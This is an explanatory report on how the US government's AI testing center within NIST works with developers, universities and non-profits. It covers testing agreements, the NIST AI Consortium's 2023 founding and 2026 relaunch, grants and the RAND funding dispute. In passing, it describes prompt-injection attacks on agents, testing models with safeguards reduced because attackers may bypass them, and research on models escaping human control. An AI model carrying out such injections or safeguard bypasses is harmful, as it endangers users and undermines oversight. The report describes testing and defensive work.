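# How US government AI safety bodies work with companies, universities and non-profits

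## What the US center is and why it needs outside partners

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small unit of the United States Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and security weaknesses. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 until the autumn of 2026. The center cannot order a company to hand over a model, so its staff can examine a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) before release only if the developer lets them. They also rely on universities, non-profits and other federal agencies for some of the expertise this requires.

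### A measurement agency

The Commerce Department founded the center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The department's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* describes NIST as "one of the nation's oldest physical science laboratories". NIST's scientists calibrate instruments, run time services and sell reference materials, which are samples of known composition that other laboratories use to check their equipment.

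NIST calls itself "a non-regulatory agency" in *Our Leadership Team*. It measures things and publishes guidance, but has no power of its own to make anyone follow that guidance. Companies may use or ignore its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, for example, which is a guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI products. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report of November 2026, contrasts this with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. The center can test an AI system if the developer provides access, but it can't impose any requirements afterwards.

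NIST and the center cannot punish a company that works with them, but the Commerce Department, which oversees both, can. In June 2026 the department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to Financial Express.

The testing covers several kinds of risk. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruiting notice from December 2025, describes evaluations of whether models can find software vulnerabilities and write code that exploits them, and of what they can do in designing biological molecules. Staff also attack AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. One method is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent will read. Other staff assess foreign models, write voluntary guidelines, and work on the statistics of testing, such as how much uncertainty to attach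 to a score.

### Three names and two purposes

The US government announced the AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended. The institute was part of NIST's response to an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI that President Biden had just signed. Its original purpose was broad. NIST (2023) wanted to improve organizations' ability to evaluate AI systems, and its officials spoke of privacy, "impacted communities" and benefits reaching people in a "safe and equitable way". NIST sought partners with skills ranging from AI metrology (the science of measuring AI systems) to economic analysis.

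Howard Lutnick, Commerce secretary under President Trump, changed the center's purpose and removed "Safety" from its name. ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) dates the change to June 3, 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave the center six tasks and made it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. The center was to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden malicious behavior in the adversaries' systems, and coordinate with the military and intelligence agencies. Trump's AI Action Plan later added seventeen assignments.

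After the change, the center still tested models and wrote voluntary guidance, and it still relied on agreements that companies were free to refuse. But one of the six tasks Lutnick set requires it to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This fits awkwardly with the testing, because the same small office examines companies' products and argues against foreign rules that those companies may dislike.

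The center got its third name because the federal government changed its term for AI. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the order that the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The text, which Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The new term has the old term's legal definition for now, so it covers the same technology. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the next day. The center's new name was in use by October 12, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

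The order has no provision about the center, so the link between them is an inference, though an easy one. The center's purpose barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as the 2025 statement, nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The order does not require agencies to alter existing contracts and grants, so partners did not have to redo any paperwork because of it.

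### Where the center sits

The Associated Press called the center "an independent division of the Commerce Department" in November 2026. It also reported that the center's acting director was the head of its "parent institute", which is odd for an independent body.

Official documents mostly place the center within NIST. The Commerce Department promised in June 2025 that the center would "continue to operate within NIST", and NIST (2025) repeated the promise a week later in slides for its advisory committee. The recruiting notice of December 2025 and the May 2026 announcement of new company agreements also placed the center within NIST. When the center's director resigned that July, NIST's own director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The center's page under its third name lacks the sentence about operating within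 NIST, which points the other way. But the page is on NIST's website, and NIST still referred to "NIST's Center" in its list of news in November 2026.

The center is best understood as a part of NIST with its own director's post. It formally reports through NIST to the Commerce secretary, although by November 2026 the White House had asked the center's officials to report to it informally.

The center also lacked a firm legal basis, at least until the summer of 2026. On June 25 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into statute and authorize its funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, an administration can change the center's name and tasks without a vote of Congress, as Lutnick did in 2025. Such a change may leave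 a partner working toward a different purpose from the one it signed on for.

### What the center lacks

According to the Associated Press, the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. That has to cover staff, offices in San Francisco and Washington, and whatever computing the center pays for. But the center most needs access to models that no one outside the developer has seen, and even a much larger budget would not buy that.

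The center needs developers as partners partly so that it can test models before release. If a tester learns only after a model goes on sale that it can help someone break into a power company's network, customers may already know. Early access gives the developer time to act. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the May 2026 announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

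The center also needs versions of models that the public never gets, with the safeguards turned down or off. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and often add filters to block what the training misses. If a tester asks such a model for help with a pathogen and it refuses, the tester learns something about the refusal but almost nothing about the model's knowledge of pathogens. The center needs to measure that knowledge because an attacker may find a way around the safeguards, or steal the model and remove them. When a developer keeps a model on its own servers, only the developer can supply a version with reduced safeguards. Developers "frequently" do so, according to the May 2026 announcement.

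The center also needs computing power. A model that completes a hacking task once may fail at it the next nine times, so testers have to run each task repeatedly, and a long task for an agent can use a lot of machine time on each run. If the model stays with its developer, the developer usually supplies the machines. For a model that anyone can download, such as the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro that the center evaluated in April 2026, testers have to find machines elsewhere. As early as 2023, NIST asked prospective partners for infrastructure and for space to host researchers, as well as for models and data.

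The center also needs subject experts to judge whether a model's plan for making a toxin would work in a laboratory, or whether a flaw it claims to have found in a program is real. A measurement specialist can work out how many trials a test needs but can't grade these answers. In a December 2025 recruiting notice, the center asked for cyber experts, biosecurity experts, and computational and structural biologists, alongside software engineers and AI researchers. It offered federal jobs, guest researcher posts and collaborations with non-profits. The center is recruiting many of these people from the same labor market as the companies whose models it tests, while offering federal pay.

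Some of the expertise the center lacks is elsewhere in the government. The center convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on the national-security risks of AI and regularly give feedback on evaluations. This lets the center offer developers something in return that they cannot get by hiring biologists, such as the intelligence community's view of what a hostile state is trying to build.

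### The legal instruments

This kind of exchange needs a written agreement, and the type of agreement determines many of the terms. The rules below generally apply under federal law and practice, but individual agreements can differ.

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside party share work on a project. Congress authorized it in 1986 to bring the laboratories' research closer to industry. The partner may pay the laboratory, but the laboratory may contribute only non-cash resources such as staff time, equipment and premises. Each side normally owns what its own employees invent. The government keeps a free license to use the partner's inventions, and the partner can get a license to the laboratory's. The laboratory may also withhold certain results from the public for up to five years, which appeals to firms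 with secrets to protect. Either side can usually leave by giving written notice. NIST requires members of its AI consortium, a large group it set up alongside the institute, to sign a CRADA, but may offer a separate agreement to organizations that cannot lawfully sign one. The center also has a CRADA with a single non-profit, OpenMined.

A testing agreement is a voluntary agreement between the center and one developer that gives the government access to that developer's models. Federal law has no special category for it. The May 2026 announcement covers tests before and after release, information sharing and work in classified settings. It mentions no payment in either direction and no rule on who owns or may publish the findings. The developer keeps its model, and any changes it makes in response to the findings are voluntary. No statute obliges a developer to sign, so one that left would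 risk its standing with the government more than any penalty from NIST. The terms can also change for a developer that stays, as they did when the center renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan.

The government uses grants and cooperative agreements to pay for work that serves a public purpose. Agency staff join in the work under a cooperative agreement but are mostly not involved under a grant. A university or non-profit can normally keep the patents on what it invents and owns what it writes, and the government gets a license to use both. Either the recipient or the agency can end the award, and in many cases the agency can do so because the work no longer fits the agency's priorities. NIST gave Carnegie Mellon University a single award of $6 million for a center on testing AI systems, which is more than half of what the US center receives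 in a year.

Under a contract, the agency buys something for its own use, such as a set of test questions or a piece of software, and usually gets broad rights to use the data that the contractor produces. The government can cancel for its own convenience if it pays for the work done so far, but a contractor that quits before finishing is in breach.

Temporary assignments provide staff rather than money or models. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a university, a state government or an eligible non-profit, but not a company, can lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The two employers negotiate who pays the salary, and either can end the arrangement early. Who owns the work depends on the terms of the assignment and the person's status, since US law gives no copyright in what federal employees write as part of their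 job. NIST's guest researchers instead work at the agency under an agreement with it, and their home institutions often continue to pay them.

The table gives the usual bargain for each type of partner.

| Partner | Usual contribution | Usual return |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model developers | Unreleased models, versions with reduced safeguards, technical information | Findings in time to act on them, feedback from government specialists, one main contact in the government |
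| Other companies | Products, data, staff time, infrastructure | An early part in work on guidelines and voluntary standards |
| Universities | Researchers, measurement methods, knowledge of biology or cyber security | Research funding, guest posts, access to federal scientists |
| Non-profits | Testing methods and software, knowledge of how AI affects particular groups | A voice in how the government tests AI, joint projects, sometimes funding |

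## The consortium open to any qualified organization, 2023 to 2026

NIST's largest partnership on AI is a membership group that any organization with relevant skills can apply to join. NIST founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, to support the new institute, and renamed it the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026. Members sign a standard cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) and contribute staff time, data, software or meeting space. They work on methods for measuring AI systems, such as how to design a test or document a dataset. Security-sensitive tests of particular models take place under separate agreements between the center and individual developers.

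### From letter of interest to working group

NIST began recruiting on November 2, 2023, the day after the US government announced the institute. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, NIST invited companies, universities, non-profits and other government bodies to send a letter of interest. Each letter had to describe the organization's intended role, its expertise, and the products, services or data it would use. NIST told applicants to leave out trade secrets because it would not treat anything in the letters as proprietary.

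The notice listed seventeen kinds of expertise. Some were technical, such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Others came from the social sciences, such as psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities and traits. Psychometricians study whether an exam measures the ability it is meant to measure, a question that also arises for people who write tests for AI models.

NIST first set a deadline of December 2 for letters, with a workshop on November 17 for organizations that wanted to know more. It then extended the deadline to January 15, 2024. NIST received more than 600 letters, and just over 200 organizations were members when Secretary Raimondo launched the consortium on February 8. After that, NIST stopped accepting new applicants but kept admitting organizations that had applied in time.

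NIST promised to select complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. This is an odd way to choose research partners, since it rewards speed more than ability. It also can't fully explain who joined. NIST has never reported many more than 290 members, so more than half of the applicants did not join. Some may have applied too late, failed a check or disliked the agreement, but NIST's figures don't separate these cases.

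NIST also screens and verifies every applicant under "internal processes and procedures" before inviting it to sign, according to its July 2026 guidance, *AI Consortium FAQs*. The guidance does not explain what the screeners look for, and the 2023 notice did not mention screening. First come, first served therefore applies only to organizations that pass the screening.

If an organization passes, someone with the legal authority to bind it then signs the CRADA. The organization names a project team and a principal investigator, who is its main contact for research. On the current application form, an organization that has not picked a team can type "UNKNOWN". NIST estimates that the form takes about five minutes. Individuals cannot join on their own. Foreign organizations can join, and NIST encourages them to apply.

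Members then work in groups on particular subjects. The five subjects in 2024 were managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI), evaluations, red-teaming, and the safety and security of models. Neither the 2023 notice nor the 2026 guidance has a rule for assigning members to groups, but the answers in the letter about roles and expertise are the obvious basis.

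### Who joined

NIST published a list of the founding members in February 2024. It has 225 entries but only 224 members, because Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organizes public tests of AI models, appears twice. Five of the members were provisional, including the developer Stability AI and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions. The table sorts the members by type. A few fit more than one type, and non-profit hospital groups and research institutes count as non-profits.

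| Type | Members | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 117 | 52% | Google, Pfizer, Deere & Company |
| Non-profits and associations | 66 | 29% | METR, RAND, UnidosUS |
| Universities and their institutes | 38 | 17% | Carnegie Mellon, Ohio State, Syracuse |
| Government bodies | 3 | 1% | California and Kansas technology departments |

About eleven of the non-profits, such as the Bank Policy Institute and the National Retail Federation, represent industries. Together with the companies, they made up about 57% of the founding membership. The universities' share is slightly inflated because the University of Oklahoma and the University at Buffalo each had two entries.

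Most of the member companies do not build frontier models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI joined, along with seven banks, the five large consulting and accounting firms Accenture, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, and a seed company, Beck's Superior Hybrids. These other companies mostly buy AI systems or advise others on them, and they would be affected by the testing methods NIST recommended. xAI, which signed a testing agreement with the center in May 2026, was not a founding member.

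The non-profits had quite different concerns. Apollo Research, METR and Redwood Research study whether advanced models could become dangerous or escape human control. The National Fair Housing Alliance and the Leadership Conference Education Fund work on civil rights, and are more concerned with how AI affects who gets a mortgage or a job. NIST's original purpose for the consortium was broad enough to include both kinds of work.

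NIST also published members' statements explaining why they had joined. Some offered specific contributions. Adobe, for example, wanted to share what it had learned from an open standard for recording where an image came from. Citadel AI, a Japanese startup, maintained a free toolkit for evaluating language models. Civic Hacker, a small software firm, promised "personnel, software, prototypes, and memos". California's technology department expected its guidelines to help state agencies decide whether to use a particular generative AI system.

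Many statements were also marketing. Backpack Healthcare called itself the only pediatric mental health company in the consortium, and Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, described itself as a partner in establishing it. Other companies openly wanted influence. Altana, a supply-chain company, hoped to "help shape the guidelines", and Amazon wanted to help inform international standards "in the interest of our customers". A company that joins early can argue about a measurement before its competitors or regulators start using it.

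The membership grew during 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* put it at more than 290 organizations that December. NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) gave the same figure the following June, as did NIST's slides from March 2026. But when NIST relaunched the consortium in May 2026, it cited "more than 280" organizations. Some members may have left, or NIST may have counted differently.

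### The 2023 agreement

NIST released an evaluation copy of the consortium's CRADA so that applicants could read the terms before signing. Each member pays NIST $1,000 a year under the agreement. With 280 members, the fees bring in at most $280,000 a year, which is 2.8% of the $10 million the center receives and might pay for one or two specialists. NIST needs the members for their labor and knowledge more than for their fees.

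As with any CRADA, NIST cannot pay members for their work, so each member has to pay its own staff. This is easy for a bank or a large software company, which probably has someone whose job already includes standards and policy, but a civil-rights group with a dozen employees has to take the hours from other work. An organization can therefore be a member but contribute little, which makes membership a poor guide to who shaped the results.

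Members of the consortium give advice and help with research, but NIST has final authority over the work. Although companies made up just over half of the founding members, they could not use that majority to vote weak guidance through, and civil-society members could not veto guidance they thought too weak. This arrangement made it easy for NIST to change the consortium's direction when the administration's priorities changed.

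The agreement protects proprietary information that members share, subject to the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records. The act exempts confidential business information, so a trade secret is fairly safe in NIST's files. But NIST cannot use a contract to withhold a record that the law requires it to release, so a cautious company would avoid sharing anything it could not accept becoming public.

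Results go through a 30-day review before publication. This gives the parties time to find confidential material in a draft and should not delay a research paper for long.

The rule on inventions differs most from an ordinary CRADA. Consortium members give inventions from the joint work to the public domain, where anyone can use them for free, instead of keeping what their own employees invent. This makes sense for measurement, because a method of testing AI systems is far more useful if every laboratory can use it and compare scores, and a patent would make that harder. But the rule also gives companies a reason to keep their most valuable ideas out of the consortium. The likely result is plenty of work on shared templates and test methods, and little on anything that a member hopes to sell.

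Joining requires a five-minute form and $1,000 a year, and a member can leave on 30 days' notice. These light terms help explain why so many organizations applied, and they make membership alone weak evidence of commitment.

### Why the consortium does not test unreleased models

Clause 4.6 of the 2023 agreement excludes security-sensitive tests of specific models from the consortium's work. A company has to sign a separate agreement if it wants the center to test whether its unreleased model can help someone make a pathogen. Anthropic and OpenAI signed separate agreements in 2024.

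The consortium's other terms explain why. Its members include direct competitors, so a developer would be unwise to describe an unreleased product there. The consortium is also meant to publish its results and put its inventions in the public domain. If testers find a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a toxin, nobody should publish it before the developer has fixed the problem. Such tests may also involve classified information about real weapons, which NIST could hardly share with nearly 300 organizations, some of them foreign.

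In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) showed how the center divided its partners by the end of March 2026. Three frontier developers had memorandums of understanding for testing. These waived the developers' terms of service, because testers would otherwise violate them by trying to break a model's safeguards. Results went back to the developers in confidence.

The consortium was in a different group of agreements, which gave the center access to companies' data on how AI is spreading and to private benchmarks, which are sets of test questions that their owners keep off the internet so that models cannot learn the answers. NIST also listed METR, Scale AI, RAND, SecureBio and Carnegie Mellon by name in this group, separately from the consortium's 290 or more members, although all five had been founding members of the consortium. The center's closest outside partners evidently did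 at least some of their work with it one to one.

### What the working groups produced

The 2023 notice gave the consortium nine tasks, including creating guidelines for industry, benchmarks for potentially harmful abilities, secure ways to develop generative AI, places to test AI systems, tools for authenticating digital content, and criteria for the skills AI workers need. The consortium's members were volunteers, and even a well-funded organization would have struggled to do all of this.

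The best public account of the consortium's results is from December 2024, when members met in person for the first time, at the University of Maryland. They presented work on three subjects. The first was a voluntary template for organizations to report how they manage the risks of generative AI, based on NIST's guidance on the subject. The second was how to evaluate whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. This work covered what the model can do, how an attacker might use it, and how to test for that. The third was an assessment of how to stop people from misusing models that a company offers as an online service.

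The chemical and biological work was close to the center's later priorities. But NIST described each piece of work in a sentence or two, without naming the members who did it or giving their findings in any detail. It also mentioned no presentation on synthetic content, one of the groups' five subjects, or on places to test AI systems, one of the nine tasks listed in the notice.

Tracing members' influence on NIST's guidance is even harder. NIST's scientists worked alongside the members, but NIST had the final say and publishes the guidance in its own name. If a bank's risk manager persuaded a group to change a definition, a reader of the finished document couldn't tell.

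In December 2023, before the consortium had any members, Democrats and Republicans on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST to complain about a lack of transparency. VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium*, which recounted the complaint, also found that NIST had released few details of how the institute would work or who would pay for it.

The criticism was sharper by the time of the relaunch. In May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. FedScoop called it "unclear what the organization has been doing". This is a little too strong, because the 2023 notice contains goals, and NIST did publish a two-page summary of the meeting in Maryland. But FedScoop is right about the larger problem, because a summary of one meeting is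 very little to show for more than two years and nearly 300 organizations.

NIST had promised in its 2023 notice that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". It has good reasons not to publish everything that members say in a working group, since they may discuss confidential products or ways to misuse a model. But it could still publish the dates of meetings, the members of each group, and a list of finished work.

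The consortium also became less active publicly. In December 2024 NIST expected to take new applications during 2025, but in March 2026 it was still telling organizations to wait for an announcement. By then the center had a new name and the administration no longer wanted to talk about AI safety, which made the name "AI Safety Institute Consortium" awkward. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for NIST to convene a "NIST AI Consortium", and in March 2026 NIST promised a "re-envisioned" consortium in its slides. The consortium was relaunched ten months after the plan.

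### The relaunch of May 2026

NIST announced the new name on May 29, 2026, and invited more organizations to join. In 2023, the consortium's purpose was to develop a "new measurement science" to promote safe and trustworthy AI. NIST (2026) keeps the measurement science but changes its aim to promoting "the development and use of AI", omitting the words safe and trustworthy. NIST also wanted the group to work on AI-enabled science and promote the use of American AI technology.

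The relaunched consortium has six task groups:

- The first writes a "zero draft" of a standard for testing whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. A zero draft is an early but thorough text that NIST hands to the private bodies that write technical standards.
- The second works on a tool kit for assessing the risks and effects of AI, which NIST will use in a program called ARIA.
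- The third looks for gaps and unanswered questions in the science of evaluating AI, and ranks them by importance.
- The fourth, called BENGAL, works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It looks for ways to stop language models from leaking sensitive information, reasoning badly or falling to attacks, so that intelligence analysts can rely on them.
- The fifth writes templates for documenting datasets, models, AI systems and the tests that people run on them.
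- The sixth shares methods for measuring what AI can do in chemistry and biology. NIST described this as restarting a group from the old consortium, so the earlier group's work had evidently stopped.

The consortium is now less closely tied to the center. NIST created it to support the AI Safety Institute, but the ARIA program belongs to the Information Technology Laboratory, another part of NIST, and BENGAL mainly serves intelligence analysts. The chemical and biological group's work is closest to the center's own testing, and the groups on evaluation methods and zero drafts could help the center indirectly.

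The consortium could eventually take on some of the sensitive research that NIST kept out of it in 2023, if an automated summary of the official notice is accurate. The summary, PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), describes separate national security research groups that NIST may set up with eligible members. NIST alone would choose the few members who take part, and only they would see the research. It would decide the rules for classified work later.

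Selection is still first come, first served, under a rule that dates from 2023. Organizations can now apply at any time, and NIST expects to review applications about twice a year. The first review was due to begin within 60 days of the notice.

Existing members do not have to apply again, but NIST's announcement requires them to sign an amendment to their CRADA that accepts the changes. The official notice said only that NIST "may" ask them to sign. By late July NIST had sent a draft of the amendment to every original member with an active agreement. An organization that had joined to work on fairness or the safety of frontier models now had to decide whether to stay in a group with a different aim, and it was free to leave.

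By October 2026, the list of expertise that NIST wants had shrunk from seventeen fields to eleven. NIST had removed AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red-teaming, fairness, the study of how people and AI work together, and "socio-technical methodologies", which are ways of studying a technology together with the people it affects. It had added security vulnerabilities. A civil-rights group could still apply, and might have something to offer on data or governance, but its main expertise is no longer on the list.

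The list does not cover all of the work. The second task group still studies risks and impacts. The B in BENGAL stands for bias, although NIST's description of the group is mostly about errors, leaks and attacks. PolicyRisk's focus areas include privacy and the authentication of digital content, which were both in the 2023 plan.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measurement science for safe and trustworthy AI | Measurement science to promote AI's development and use |
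| Applications | Open for about 75 days, then closed | Open at any time, with reviews about twice a year |
| Selection | First come, first served | First come, first served, after screening |
| Expertise sought | 17 fields, including safety, fairness and red-teaming | 11 fields, without those three |
| Public access to the work | NIST promised "open and transparent" work | NIST gives the complete list of activities to members only |
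| Members' public statements | NIST published members' own words | Members may use one fixed paragraph |
| National-security work | Sensitive tests of specific models excluded | Separate groups possible, at NIST's discretion |

The table leaves out the fee because the public record for 2026 is unclear. PolicyRisk's summary lists "no cost to join", but the summary is automated, so it is weak evidence that NIST dropped the $1,000 charge. The abstract of the official notice does not mention fees.

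### What members may say in public

The amended agreement restricts what members can tell the public. The July 2026 guidance approves one paragraph for members to use. It states that the member is collaborating with NIST in the consortium to establish a new measurement science for AI, adds that NIST does not evaluate commercial products there or endorse any product, and refers to the official notices. Members should make no further public statements about the consortium, and NIST "will take appropriate action" if it learns of any. They may repost news about NIST's work on AI only if NIST published it first.

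An organization that wants to publish an outside piece, such as an op-ed, should send the draft to the consortium's staff, who will work with NIST's public affairs office to "review and clear" it. The guidance does not limit this to articles about the consortium, though NIST probably meant only those.

NIST has a reasonable motive for some of this, because a company that advertises its membership can give customers the impression that the government has checked its product. The members' statements of 2024 show how quickly companies started to advertise. Rules against implying an endorsement are common in agreements with federal agencies. But a disclaimer would be enough to address the false impression, and the approved paragraph already has one.

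The wider ban also covers criticism. The 2023 agreement's 30-day review applied to publications from the research, whereas the new guidance extends to opinion pieces. Founding members included the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for a New American Security, which all routinely comment on government technology policy. If one of them thought that a task group had ignored evidence, the amended agreement would prevent it from saying so publicly while it remained a member. They are also best placed to answer FedScoop's question about what the consortium does.

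NIST also controls who takes part. A member's CRADA must name everyone who contributes, including temporary helpers and people who assist with the research but never deal with NIST or other members. Someone new cannot start until NIST has returned a signed amendment naming them. This may be sensible for research that involves the intelligence community or dangerous biology, but it looks excessive for a group that writes documentation templates. It will also be a nuisance for universities, where students come and go every term.

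### Activity since August 2026

NIST expected the consortium's activities to resume "in earnest" in August 2026, but there are few public signs that they did. The clearest is that NIST updated the application page on October 20. NIST replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its description of the work, in line with the president's September order, but kept the name NIST AI Consortium. Federal approval for the application form runs until September 2029, so NIST seems to expect to recruit for some time.

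In 2023 NIST wrote that the consortium's work would "be open and transparent and provide a hub" for people building a measurement science. The October 2026 page has almost the same sentence, but without "open and transparent". NIST will give the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, to members. The task groups may well have been active since August, but outsiders would have to join the consortium to find out, and as members they could disclose almost nothing about it.

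## Grants, research centers and staff from universities and non-profits, 2023 to 2026

Consortium members pay their own staff, so NIST cannot expect them to keep several researchers on one problem for years. For such long-term work, the government has to pay a university or non-profit, or hire staff from one. The US center has a small budget and provides little of this money itself. The largest awards came from other parts of NIST or from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's university research.

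### Public research with private money

NSF opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program on February 27, 2023, eight months before the government announced the AI Safety Institute. Learning-enabled systems, such as self-driving cars, have parts that learn from data. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years, with up to $800,000 for each smaller project and up to $1.5 million for each larger one (call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023). US universities and non-profit research organizations could apply.

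Applicants had to define precisely what safety meant for their system and state the conditions under which it would hold. They had to propose a way to check it and show that the check worked. Larger projects had to include experiments on a real system. NSF excluded research on protecting systems from attackers and work that would only make them more accurate.

Some of the money came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, a quarter of the planned total. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. To keep the donors from choosing who benefited, NSF barred employees of Open Philanthropy and of Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support. The donors still had some influence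 over the program's subject, because NSF built the program on goals it shared with them.

In late 2023 NSF announced the first 11 projects, worth $10.9 million in total. A Princeton team would build a supervisor that watches a robot and steps in when it is about to act unsafely. Researchers at the University of Virginia would create rare but realistic traffic situations that make driving software fail, then use them to improve it. Only two projects, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois, were clearly about generative AI. The program was useful for AI safety in the broad sense, but most of its first projects had little in common with the center's later work testing language models.

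In May 2023, NSF and NIST announced joint funding of $20 million over five years for the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), which is unrelated to the TRAINS Taskforce. The University of Maryland leads TRAILS, and its partners are George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell. The universities won the money in NSF's national competition for AI research institutes. TRAILS researchers study how people affected by an AI system can take part in designing and governing it. This work fit the AI Safety Institute's original purpose, which referred to "impacted communities", much better than it fits the center's purpose since 2025.

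### The dispute over RAND

NSF chose these partners through open calls. NIST seemed to be planning a quicker process for the AI Safety Institute's first grants. On November 2, 2023, the day NIST began recruiting for the consortium, its officials told House Science Committee staff that they intended to fund AI safety research at two outside groups, according to a spokesperson for Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chairman. She later told the press that NIST had held no apparent competition and posted no notice of the funding. NIST did not mention the plan at a public session on the institute on November 17 or at a briefing for congressional staff on December 11.

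Three Republicans and three Democrats on the committee wrote to NIST on December 14 to ask for a briefing on how the institute would award grants (Nextgov, *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding*, 2023). They also criticized the research that NIST might fund, saying that AI safety researchers too often cite one another instead of answering outside experts, and that they disagree about basic definitions. One of the six, Jay Obernolte, was not opposed to such an institute, and in 2026 he sponsored the bill to write the center into law.

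The lawmakers did not name the two groups. A press report from that month, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, identified one as RAND, a large non-profit research organization that does much of its work for the government. Its sources were an unnamed AI researcher and an unnamed policy professional at a major technology company. A footnote in the lawmakers' letter makes the sources' claim more plausible, because it cites a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not been peer-reviewed. Lucas's spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was involved, and the second group remained unidentified.

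RAND's senior staff had contributed extensively to the executive order that gave NIST its new work on AI. RAND had also received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, was a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, until he stepped down that December. Critics linked RAND's leaders to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about catastrophes from AI, and the critics thought RAND would pull the institute toward speculative dangers and away from harms that AI was already causing.

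This does not prove that RAND would have done poor work. In January 2024 it published an experiment in which teams planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some without. The plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were. A group trying to exaggerate the danger probably would not have published that result. The unnamed policy professional also worked for a technology company, which may have had its own reasons for wanting a different partner.

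The executive order gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for AI developers, and a grant competition can take months. Few organizations had RAND's combination of biosecurity researchers and experience with classified work. But NIST could have published its reasons for choosing two groups without a competition and let others object. The committee's complaint about procedure was therefore stronger than its complaint about the whole field of research.

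A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions. The agency would not confirm what its officials had told the committee's staff on November 2.

It is not publicly clear how the dispute ended. NIST does not seem to have announced a grant to RAND or explained what happened to the plan. RAND became a founding member of the consortium two months later, and by March 2026 NIST listed it among the center's individual partners. It is unclear whether the government paid RAND for its work with the center.

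### NIST's centers at Carnegie Mellon and MITRE

On September 24, 2024, NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a joint center on testing and evaluating AI. The money came from an existing NIST program for research in measurement science and engineering. NIST did not disclose how many other universities applied, if any, so outsiders can't judge how open the selection was.

The center's researchers develop measures, test procedures and software that others can use to check an AI system. Carnegie Mellon University, which calls the center AIMSEC, listed validity, privacy, security and fairness among the qualities the researchers would learn to measure better. Validity means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A high score on a medical exam, for example, is poor evidence that a model would be safe to use in a hospital.

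NIST used this award to set up the Carnegie Mellon center in support of its AI Innovation Lab, not as part of the AI Safety Institute's program. A month later, in slides for NIST's advisory committee, the agency's director presented the lab and the institute as separate parts of its work on AI (Locascio (2024), in *Intersections of AI Work at NIST*). The institute could still benefit from better test methods.

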